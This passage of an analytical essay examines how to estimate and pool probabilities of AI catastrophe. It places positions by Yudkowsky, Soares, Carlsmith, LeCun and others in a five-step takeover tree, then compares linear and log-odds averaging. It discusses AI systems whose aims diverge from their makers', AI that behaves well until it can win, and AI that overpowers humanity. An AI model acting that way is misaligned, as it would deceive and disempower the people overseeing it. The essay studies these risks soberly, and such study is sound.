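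Philip Tetlock, who developed the idea of superforecasting, is now helping to build a forecasting record for larger disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths caused by AI to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of that largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Researchers will be able to check the forecasts of smaller harms, and a forecaster who is right about accidents that kill a thousand people deserves more trust about accidents that kill a million. But accuracy on small disasters is informative about large ones only if both have the same causes. A machine that behaves well until it can win would cause very few small disasters beforehand, so a forecaster's good record on small harms could be falsely reassuring.

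Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about AI. He retells a story from the planning expert Kees van der Heijden about a large mainframe manufacturer whose strategists carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total might have been accurate, but they had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A legislator who hears only "0.38%" has a similar problem. She cannot tell whether the forecasters expect AI to stay weak, to be harmless, or to be dangerous until somebody, possibly her, stops it.

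## Where in the tree each position belongs

The published cases for near-certain doom and near-zero risk are often about different steps in the same scenario. Placing them in one tree helps show which of them contradict each other. The tree has five nodes, and each applies only if the answer at every earlier node was yes.

1. Building: somebody builds superintelligence this century.
2. Divergence: its aims differ from those its makers intended.
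3. Failed correction: nobody fixes the difference in time.
4. Power: the system is able to overpower humanity.
5. Outcome: it does so, and people end up extinct or permanently disempowered.

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the risk of catastrophe by this route, but there are other routes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep control of it and overpower every rival. The AI does what its makers want, so this scenario exits the tree at the divergence step, yet most of humanity could still permanently lose all power. A near-zero estimate of the total risk from AI has to account for that possibility too.

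### Who disputes which node

| Position | Nodes it moves | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Divergence, failed correction, power and outcome towards 1 | Training leaves a system's aims open, and people get no second try against a system that can win |
| Yampolskiy | Failed correction towards 1 | A fault eventually escapes testing in a system nobody can explain or predict |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Building towards 0 | Training data never cover enough of the world |
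| Pinker | Divergence and failed correction towards 0 | Machines have no evolved desire to rule, and engineers test what they build |
| LeCun | Divergence towards 0 | Designers write guardrails that the system cannot change |
| Belrose and Pope | Divergence and failed correction towards 0 | Developers can adjust every weight and repeat every experiment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Failed correction and power towards 0 | AI spreads slowly, and institutions limit what it may do |
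| Skeptical forecasters | Building and power towards 0 | Powerful AI takes a long time to arrive, and killing everyone is very hard |

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever build superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would follow if somebody did, so one person could believe both. Yudkowsky and Soares directly contradict Belrose and Pope, however, about what training does to a system's aims and whether developers can repair the result.

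Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy thinks anyone can reliably control a large language model, though the two look like opposites. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions guests gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They found that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. The two men disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

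On the podcast, LeCun also argued for a low value at the power node. He expected personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Someone can accept both predictions and still doubt that his guardrails will work.

This is why an evaluator can accept an author's premise without accepting his conclusion. Suppose she puts building at 90% and agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the aims will almost certainly be wrong (95%), which is the most famous premise of the case for doom. She puts failed correction at 50%, but she puts power at only 10% because she accepts Belrose's view that good AI systems would usually contain rogue ones. If she puts the outcome at 90%, the risk comes to about 4%, an estimate that neither camp would share.

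The power node is perhaps the least settled of the five. titotal, in *The bullseye framework*, expects even a general AI to be flawed, especially at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI could quickly outperform humans through any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If five independent advantages each had a 50% chance of being enough, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was. But they probably aren't independent, because each has to carry over from calculation to taking power in the physical world. If there is only a 30% chance that any of them carries over, the node's probability can't exceed 30%, however many advantages are listed.

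Some doubts belong at the outcome node. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for doom requires a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defenses establishes it. If he is right, a system might have the wrong aims and the ability to disempower humanity but no reason to do so. That lowers the probability at this node, but it doesn't show that the strong version is false.

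### How the five questions come out

The next table applies the five questions from the seismic standard to the same positions.

| Position | States a mechanism? | Does it yield the number? | Tested against data and best rival? | Could evidence lower its weight? | Outcome and conditions defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No | Partly | Hardly | Outcome yes, condition loosely |
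| Yampolskiy | Yes | No | No | Hardly | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Yes | They give none | Yes, and it did badly | Partly | Partly |
| Pinker | Yes | He gives none | Partly | Yes | No |
| LeCun | Yes | No | Not yet | Yes | No |
| Belrose and Pope | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, but without misuse |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | They give none | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Skeptical forecasters | In outline | No | Partly | Yes, slightly | Yes |

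Each of these positions offers a mechanism that could go on a branch at one or two nodes, but none of the mechanisms is strong enough to justify an overall estimate of 95% or 1%.

Evidence is least able to change the pessimists' minds, so bad news can add weight to their branches more easily than good news can remove it.

### What each extreme has to establish

Near-certain doom requires a very high probability at every node. If each of the five nodes has a probability of 98%, the total is about 90%, below the 95% threshold. Reaching 95% takes about 99% at each node, and reaching 99% takes about 99.8%. A very high probability at one node cannot make up for a low one at another. If there is a 20% chance that people correct the system in time, the total cannot exceed 80%, however certain everything else is.

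The condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis removes the building node, but the remaining four still need about 98.7% each to reach 95%.

Near-zero risk looks much easier to defend, because one node near zero is enough. If the power node is at 1%, the total risk cannot be higher than 1%, even if every other node is at 100%. But that 1% has to cover every system that any developer ever builds.

Suppose companies and governments build 1,000 superintelligent systems, and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and defeating everyone who tries to stop it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one system does this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The earlier example of 100 systems at 1% each gave the same figure, because the total is always about 63% when there are many systems and each one's chance is one divided by the number of systems. For the total to be 1%, each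 system's chance would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, because developers copy one another's methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their common training method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't, no system causes one. Each system's overall risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among the 1,000 systems is now about 10%. If the systems always failed together or not at all, that chance would be 0.1%.

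So correlation can make a low estimate defensible, but it also makes the failures that do occur more serious. In the example with the flawed method, about ten of the 1,000 systems turn dangerous together, when the defending systems are also most likely to share the flaw.

Landgrebe and Smith avoid this problem, since a proof that no machine can reach superintelligence would cover every machine. They would still have to be very sure of the proof. A reader who gives it a 90% chance of being right, and puts the risk at 20% if it is wrong, ends up with a 2% risk. To get down to 1%, she needs to be 95% sure.

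### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the best-known estimate built in stages. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He considered AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it would gain from controlling people, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

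| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
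| This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises correspond to the building node. The others correspond less closely, because Carlsmith includes power-seeking in the premise about safe design, whereas the five-node tree leaves it until the outcome. Thorstad's objection therefore applies at a different place in each tree, and people comparing probabilities node by node first have to check that they define each node the same way.

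Carlsmith acknowledges that the result is unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises gave a range from about 1% to 40%. He also calls the total a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Companies now sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, so the second premise looks close to certain, and the first looks much more likely than it did in 2021. Raising the second to 100% and the first to 95%, while leaving the rest alone, gives an overall estimate of about 9%. Carlsmith's estimate stays far below 95% even with a great deal of progress in AI, because most of his doubt is about what happens after somebody builds the systems.

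Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Soares gave the highest. Thorstad gave the lowest, putting the premise about safe design at 0.1% and the one about disempowering nearly everyone at 0.5%.

### The case against multiplying stages

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should make estimates this way. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

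Silver may have been right that Trump was a long shot in 2015, but his 50% for the later stages was a mistake. A candidate who has already won four times is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and Silver didn't allow for this. Arbital adds that people overlook other routes to the same result and tend to assign middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

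Multiplication is valid here, since the probability that several things all happen equals the product of their conditional probabilities, but conditional probabilities are hard to imagine. Suppose divergence, failed correction and power all depend on how competent companies and governments turn out to be, and there is an even chance that they are competent or incompetent. Each node goes wrong with probability 10% if they are competent and 90% if they are incompetent.

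At the outset, each of the three nodes has a 50% chance of going wrong. If the first goes wrong, the world is probably an incompetent one, so the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 82%. If the second also goes wrong, the chance for the third rises to 89%. The chance that all three go wrong is therefore 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that a careless analyst would get by multiplying the three 50% chances together.

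Bentham's Bulldog, whose five stages came to 2.6%, denies that he made this mistake. He says he assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that even then disaster seems far from guaranteed. Harms, the MIRI researcher who answered him, thinks this defense is not enough because Bentham's Bulldog also relied on an "outside view on each step", a general sense of how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms argues that the same method can also produce a high estimate of doom. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and 99% seems a modest estimate of its chance of surviving any one year, the chance of doom is 63%.

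That example counts against both camps, because anyone can push an estimate up or down by choosing which side has to pass the stages. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar point about false modesty, noting that ten trivial conditions, each capped at 99%, pull an estimate down to about 90%. Some conditions deserve 99.99%, and an analyst who won't assign that probability should leave them out of the tree.

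### What has to go right

Soares accepts that some arguments need stages but thinks Carlsmith divided the wrong side's argument into them. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* point out that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% at each stage, which gives an overall probability of about 1.6% after six stages and 12.5% after three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

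Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a version with only three premises: such AI becomes possible (65%), safe versions are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe (20%). It gives about 4.6%, nearly the same as the long version, but he tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the agreement isn't an independent check. Soares's own answers differed more, at 77% with three stages and 69% with six, and he took this as a sign that he too had fallen for the fallacy.

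In a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (So8res, 2022) lists what he thinks humanity needs to survive: researchers have to foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, the first organization to reach AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody may leak the technology to someone less careful. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

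Most of this list fits inside the failed-correction node. If correction needs four independent things and each has a 70% chance, it succeeds 24% of the time, so the probability at this node is 76%. Soares's list is therefore compatible with Carlsmith's stages. Catastrophe still requires all five nodes to go wrong, even if successful correction depends on several things.

But Soares's stages need the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's. If they also depend on general competence, survival is likelier than multiplying their probabilities suggests, for the same reason that doom was in the earlier example. Three requirements that each have a 50% chance would all be met 36.5% of the time, not 12.5%. Soares concedes this, saying that adding more problems can't drive his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, a chance he thinks is small.

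There may also be more than one way to correct a system. Developers might find a better training method, other AI systems might catch the fault, or a frightened government might shut everything down. If three independent ways each had a 24% chance of working, the node's probability would fall from 76% to 44%. Replying to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that survival strictly requires every item on such a list, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. The reader titotal complained that the 2022 post also relied on an unlisted premise, that an early rogue AI would win.

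Carlsmith's general answer is that some events do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning during a shark attack. The analyst's job is to find the stages an argument actually has and to give any hidden factor that links several of them its own node. This seems right, and it applies to both sides. In the five-node tree, competence would come first, with separate probabilities below it for a competent world and an incompetent one.

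### What remains after the arithmetic

Correcting for the fallacy narrows the gap between Carlsmith and Soares but doesn't close it. Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering a higher probability that trillion-dollar damage would lead to total disempowerment. Raising that probability from 40% to 70% would increase his original overall estimate from 5% to about 9%.

The three-premise versions show where the rest of the gap comes from. Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for such AI becoming possible, 2.7 times for safe design being difficult, and almost 5 times for unsafe systems leading to catastrophe. They disagree most about whether people would respond to a serious failure before a fatal one, and no rule about multiplying probabilities can settle that disagreement.

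Soares expects few useful warnings, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, just as he thinks they wasted the one from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reaction against nuclear power after much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an AI killed 50 million people and the world had to turn off the internet to stop it, he can imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centers.

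The break-ins of 2026 did far less damage than either of them had in mind. Together with OpenAI's later decision to hold back a model, they are modest evidence against assigning the failed-correction node a probability near 100%. They don't support a probability near zero, because OpenAI acted voluntarily and could reverse its decision, and its competitors did not have to follow.

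## What extreme branches do to the result

Carlsmith and Soares still disagree after every correction. An analyst who takes both seriously has to combine their estimates with more extreme ones. The two usual methods treat estimates near 0% or 100% very differently.

The example below uses invented numbers. Five theories each give an overall probability of catastrophe. A real tree would have narrower questions at its nodes, but a single node is enough to show the effect.

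| Theory | Probability of catastrophe | Weight | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| B | 30% | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| C | 5% | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| D | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The weighted mean, or linear pool, is 13.2%. Theory A has 5% of the weight but accounts for more than a third of the total. Theory E has 10% of the weight and adds almost nothing to the total, but it still lowers the mean by taking weight from the other theories.

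If the analyst drops A and scales up the other weights to sum to one, the pooled estimate falls to 8.7%. Dropping E instead raises it to 14.7%, and dropping both gives 9.7%.

Clipping the extreme estimates changes the result much less. If she keeps all five theories but moves A down to 90% and E up to 1%, the pooled estimate is still 12.9%. Raising A from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.05 percentage points, but doubling A's weight to 0.10 takes the pooled estimate to 17.7%. Under a linear pool, then, people would do better to argue about how much weight the theory deserves than about whether doom is 90% or 99% likely.

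A has more influence than E because it is further from the other theories. A is about 90 points above the average of the theories without it (8.7%), while E is only about 15 points below the average without it (14.7%). Each extra point of weight on A therefore adds roughly 0.9 points to the pooled estimate, and each extra point on E removes roughly 0.15. If most of the theories had values near 90%, E would have more influence.

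### The mean and the median

The weighted median is the value with half of the weight on either side. It is 5% with all five theories, and stays at 5% whichever endpoint the analyst drops. That stability is attractive given the trouble over attenuation expert 5. The drawback is that A's value could fall from 99% to 6% without changing the median.

This is a serious defect for decisions. If a catastrophe counts as a $100 trillion loss, the expected loss in the example is $13.2 trillion, but a legislature that used the median would put it at $5 trillion. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that if a decision needs a single figure, the mean is always preferable to a fractile such as the median, partly because cost-benefit analysis relies on means.

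OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which cover a US earthquake model, warn that outlier branches can dominate the average. Alongside the mean, they show where it falls within the full range of branch results. If it is far from the 50th percentile, outliers are probably responsible. In the AI example, theories with 75% of the weight give a probability below the mean. A reader who sees that figure next to the 13.2% knows to look at A and B.

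### Averaging log-odds instead

The main alternative uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the log-odds, which are 0 for 50%, −4.6 for 1%, −9.2 for 0.01% and +4.6 for 99%. As a probability approaches 0 or 1, its log-odds fall or rise without limit.

The log-odds pool is the weighted mean of the log-odds, turned back into a probability. For the five theories it is:

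0.05 × 4.60 + 0.20 × (−0.85) + 0.40 × (−2.94) + 0.25 × (−4.60) + 0.10 × (−9.21) ≈ −3.19

That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 24, or a probability of 4.0%. This is less than a third of the linear result for the same theories and weights.

| Treatment of the five theories | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| Drop A (99%) | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Drop E (0.01%) | 14.7% | 7.5% |
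| Drop both | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Clip to between 1% and 90% | 12.9% | 5.5% |
| Change E to 0.000001% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Change E to exactly 0 | 13.2% | 0% |

Clipping lowers the linear pool but raises the log-odds pool. The log-odds pool rises because moving E up to 1% raises its log-odds by about 4.6, while moving A down to 90% lowers its log-odds by only about 2.4, and E has twice A's weight. Without clipping, each tenfold drop in E's probability lowers its log-odds by another 2.3, which at a weight of 0.10 cuts the pooled odds by about 21%. A proponent with a tenth of the weight can therefore push the pooled probability as close to zero as he likes by adding zeros after the decimal point. One with a twentieth of the weight can push it toward 100% by adding nines, though more slowly.

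If a theory gives a probability of exactly zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, so the pooled probability is zero even if that theory has a weight of one in a million. If another theory gives a probability of exactly 100%, the pooled probability is undefined. For this reason, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) allows this kind of pooling only when everyone gives every possible outcome a probability above zero. An analyst who reads an impossibility argument as "0%" and pools log-odds therefore lets that argument settle the question.

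### Why anyone would average log-odds

The attraction of logarithmic pooling, which averages experts' log-odds, is that very low probabilities affect the result. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3%, while the linear pool is 25%. The linear pool would still be 25% if the first expert had said one in a billion, so it ignores any good reason the expert might have for choosing between those two numbers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the advantage similarly, saying that logarithmic pooling takes experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability.

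Dietrich and List emphasize a more formal argument, called external Bayesianity. When the whole group learns something new, updating their opinions and then pooling them should give the same result as pooling first and then updating.

Suppose everyone agrees that some incident is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so updating on it triples the odds. The log-odds pool goes from 4.0% to 11.0% whether the analyst updates the five theories before or after averaging them. The linear pool gives 22.4% if she updates first, but 31.3% if she averages first. With the linear pool, someone who controlled when the news came out could choose between the two answers.

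The discrepancy comes from keeping the original weights after the incident. The incident was almost three times as probable under theory A as under theory E, so A should gain weight relative to E. Bayes' rule raises A's weight from 5% to about 12% and lowers E's from 10% to about 8%. When all five weights are revised this way, updating first also gives 31.3%.

Elkin and Pettigrew make the same point with a horse race in *Opinion Pooling* (2025). Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. They are equally expert, so they start with equal weights. Then a newspaper reports that Sugar won. It would be odd to still weight them equally when pooling their views about today's race, yet external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same. In a logic tree, the weights are probabilities that theories are right, so analysts ought to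 revise them when evidence arrives.

### Why a tree should average probabilities

The strongest argument for the linear pool is that it follows from what the branches mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who has several models and believes that one of them is roughly correct but doesn't know which. If theory A has a 5% chance of being right, and catastrophe has a 99% chance if it is, then A contributes 4.95 percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe. Adding up these contributions is ordinary probability theory. No similar argument justifies averaging the log-odds of mutually exclusive theories.

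Dietrich and List offer a different defense of linear pooling. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pools are the only ones that preserve opinions everyone shares and base the pooled probability of an event only on the probabilities people gave to that event. Because of the second property, whoever sets the agenda can't change the result by adding or removing other questions.

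Log-odds pools don't have this protection, and the failure can be large. For example, two experts might both put catastrophe at 50%, but one divides this into 49% for extinction and 1% for permanent disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. If the analyst asks only about catastrophe, the log-odds pool is 50%. If she asks about extinction, disempowerment and neither, the equivalent method takes the geometric mean for each outcome and rescales the means to sum to one. The means are 7%, 7% and 50%, so after rescaling the probability of catastrophe is only 22%, even though both experts put it at 50%. Elkin and Pettigrew show a milder version with two forecasters who agree about the chance of rain but not about how heavy it will be.

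The log-odds pool can still be useful for combining forecasters, who are not rival theories. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that it beats the linear pool on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. One of them simulated experts who all watch the same evidence accumulate but stop watching at different times. The most extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longest, so a method that gives more weight to extreme forecasts does better.

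That assumption is doubtful for AI. Yudkowsky, Pinker and their critics have had access to much the same published arguments, and a person can go from 99% to 99.99% without learning anything new. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that an unreliable source can shift an average of log-odds without limit, but its effect on an average of probabilities cannot exceed its weight.

But a linear pool does nothing to limit the effect of a bad branch that already has weight. Another commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the log-odds pool gives about 1 in 20 million. The linear arithmetic is correct, and the mistake was giving a tenth of the weight to somebody who doesn't understand lotteries. The NRC forbids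 courtesy weights to prevent this kind of mistake.

The same numbers can also arise when the tenth person is right. In a reply to the lottery example, ten people estimate the chance that within a year you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the coronavirus, and says 1 in 10. No formula can distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, so someone has to look at the reasons behind the estimates before weighting them.

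### The chance that the argument is wrong

Both pools take each theory's value as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, question that step. They were writing about fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for which physicists had produced extremely low estimates. Someone who calculates a probability, they argue, has really calculated it on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

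P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the argument's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the probability that the argument is sound. The second term requires a separate estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

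Mistakes like this happen even in careful work. One safety analysis for an American collider took about 30 steps to reach an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The analysis treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed anything else. The experts had missed this gap, though it did no harm because the corrected estimate was even lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a small number by itself.

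Arguments about AI are much looser than arguments about particles. If an analyst trusts one of them at 80%, which is generous, and uses 5% as the fallback, the two extremes become:

- For 99%: 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 80.2%
- For 0.01%: 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.008%

The high claim falls by 19 percentage points, about a fifth of its value, while the low claim rises by one point, a hundredfold increase. Which change looks bigger depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. The same distinction separates the linear pool from the log-odds pool.

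Doubt about the underlying argument raises an estimate of near-zero risk and lowers an estimate of near-certain doom. If the argument for a figure close to zero is flawed, almost any estimate that replaces it will be higher, and Ord and colleagues note that the reverse holds for claims close to certainty. They accept that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a middling estimate as raise it.

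### Doubt about a theory and doubt about its number

Theory A's weight of 5% already means that the analyst thinks A is 95% likely to be wrong. If she then cuts the probability of doom on A's branch from 99% to 80% because A might be wrong, she counts the same doubt twice. The other theories' branches are supposed to cover the cases where A is wrong.

If A's 99% estimate gets 80% trust and the remaining 20% goes to the 8.7% average of the other four theories, the total falls to 12.3%. Keeping A's estimate at 99% and cutting its weight from 5% to 4% gives exactly the same total.

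Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds: inadequate theories, inadequate models and miscalculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. A model can be inadequate even when the theory behind it is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.

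In a logic tree, the first kind of mistake should be reflected in a branch's weight, and the other two in the estimate inside the branch. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that training leaves a system's aims open and still be wrong about the 99% figure, because they underestimated how well other AI systems would contain a rogue one. That would be the same kind of error as the one made in the Castle Bravo test.

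Applying the same 80% trust and 5% fallback to all five theories, to allow for this second kind of error, changes their values to 80.2%, 25%, 5%, 1.8% and 1.0%. The linear pool falls from 13.2% to 11.6%, and the log-odds pool rises from 4.0% to 5.8%. More importantly, the log-odds pool is no longer so sensitive to theory E. Changing E's original claim from 0.01% to 0.000001%, or even to zero, leaves the result at 5.8%, because a branch with 80% trust and a 5% fallback can't fall below 1%. Much of the trouble with log-odds pooling comes from using probabilities that nobody could justify.

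### Where the fallback decides

Ord and colleagues call the fallback the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and say that in the collider case "we really have very little idea" what it should be. Its value matters only moderately for near-certain doom but can determine the whole answer for near-zero risk, as these results with 80% trust show.

| Fallback | A claim of 99% becomes | A claim of 0.01% becomes |
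|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 83% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 89% | 10% |

The proponent's original 0.01% has almost no effect on the right-hand column. Once the fallback reaches 5%, nearly all of the estimate is the 20% doubt multiplied by the fallback.

The fallback estimate, used if the argument fails, also determines which extreme view is harder to maintain. With a 5% fallback, a 99% estimate of doom stays at or above 95% only if the argument for it deserves about 96% trust, while a 0.01% estimate stays at or below 1% with just over 80% trust. With a 50% fallback, staying within those limits requires about 92% trust for doom and 98% for near-zero risk.

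A proponent can rely less on the fallback by adding a second argument. The collider physicists did this for black holes. They argued first that any black hole would evaporate. They then argued that one that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed its charge, which made cosmic rays a good test, and finally that dense stars would have been destroyed long ago if such objects were dangerous. If two independent arguments each support a risk of 0.01% and each is 80% likely to be sound, both fail only 4% of the time, and with a 5% fallback the risk comes to about 0.2%. A skeptic about AI might pair an argument that superintelligence is very hard to build with one that institutions would contain it. The two would have to fail for different reasons, though, and a habit of underestimating machines would undermine both.

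The two sides of the AI debate would also disagree about the fallback, because each expects something different when an argument fails. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, so he would probably choose a high fallback, and one of 99% would leave the claim of doom unchanged. Someone who starts from the historical rate of human extinction would choose a fallback close to zero and keep most of her optimism. The 5% in the example happens to match the median answer that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Using the 10% median from the 2024 survey would turn the claim of 0.01% into 2%, which is no longer near-zero risk.

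## Include, clip, drop or report separately: rules for the ends of the range

Pooling formulas can't show whether an estimate of 99% comes from a good theory or a bad one, so somebody has to decide what goes into the tree. People who combine estimates tend to follow one of five rules for the ends of the range, often without stating it. The table shows the result of applying each rule to Yudkowsky's 99.5% and the 0.01% that lists of estimates attribute to LeCun.

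| Rule | Yudkowsky's 99.5% | LeCun's 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Include every position that serious people hold | Goes in at 99.5% | Goes in at 0.01% |
| Include only what passes evaluation | The theory may go in, but the figure does not | The theory may go in, but the figure does not |
| Clip to fixed limits, such as 1% and 90% | Becomes 90% | Becomes 1% |
| Drop the extremes symmetrically | Out | Out |
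| Keep endpoint views out of the mean and report them separately | Gets its own scenario | Gets its own scenario |

### Every position that serious people hold

Including everyone is attractive because nobody has to decide whose answers to exclude. Morgan and Keith's published chart showed every expert's answer, including that of the climate scientist who expected almost no warming. The same policy would keep the answer of a lone dissenter who turned out to be right.

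But someone still has to decide who is serious and how many positions there are. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to Yudkowsky (99.5%), Yampolskiy (99.99%), Belrose and Pope (1%), the skeptical forecasters of 2023 (0.12%) and LeCun (0.01%). The mean is 40%. If she then merges Yampolskiy with Yudkowsky because she thinks they rely on much the same account of wrong aims, the mean falls to 25%, although the evidence about AI hasn't changed. Splitting either camp into more positions would likewise give it more weight in the mean.

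The five figures also describe different outcomes, since Belrose and Pope leave out misuse and the forecasters include outcomes other than extinction. The rule can't be applied to Pinker, Landgrebe and Smith, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who give no number, unless the analyst makes one up for them. Including everyone is the right policy for a survey, which reports what people think, but the weights in a tree are supposed to be probabilities that theories are right.

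### Only what passes evaluation

Under the NRC's rule, a team judges each theory, leaves out the ones that aren't credible, and weights the others on their merits. It may not give a rejected theory a small weight as a courtesy, but it should give 2% to a theory that it thinks has a 2% chance of being right.

Under this rule, the divergence node would include Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training leaves a system's aims open, and the failed correction node would include their claim that people get no second try. The rule would exclude the halting problem but could admit Yampolskiy's concern about faults that escape testing. LeCun's guardrails would need one branch for whether they work and another for whether companies adopt them. Landgrebe and Smith's theory would start at the building node with a low weight because its record is poor.

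The tree can still produce extreme results when the overall figures are left out. Suppose divergence, failed correction and power each have a branch at 99%, and evaluators give each of those branches a weight of 30%. If the weights are independent, the route through all three has a weight of 2.7%, and on that route there is a 97% chance that all three go wrong. The tree would then include near-certain doom, given superintelligence, even though no one entered it as an overall figure. The same happens at the low end, and in both cases an evaluator can see which branches are responsible.

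The rule is slow and expensive, though, and it gives a great deal of power to the evaluators.

### Clipping to fixed limits

Clipping takes much less work. An analyst announces in advance that no one's estimate may go below 1% or above 90%. In the invented example of the five theories, clipping hardly changed the linear pool. It also prevents anyone from dominating a log-odds pool by adding zeros after the decimal point.

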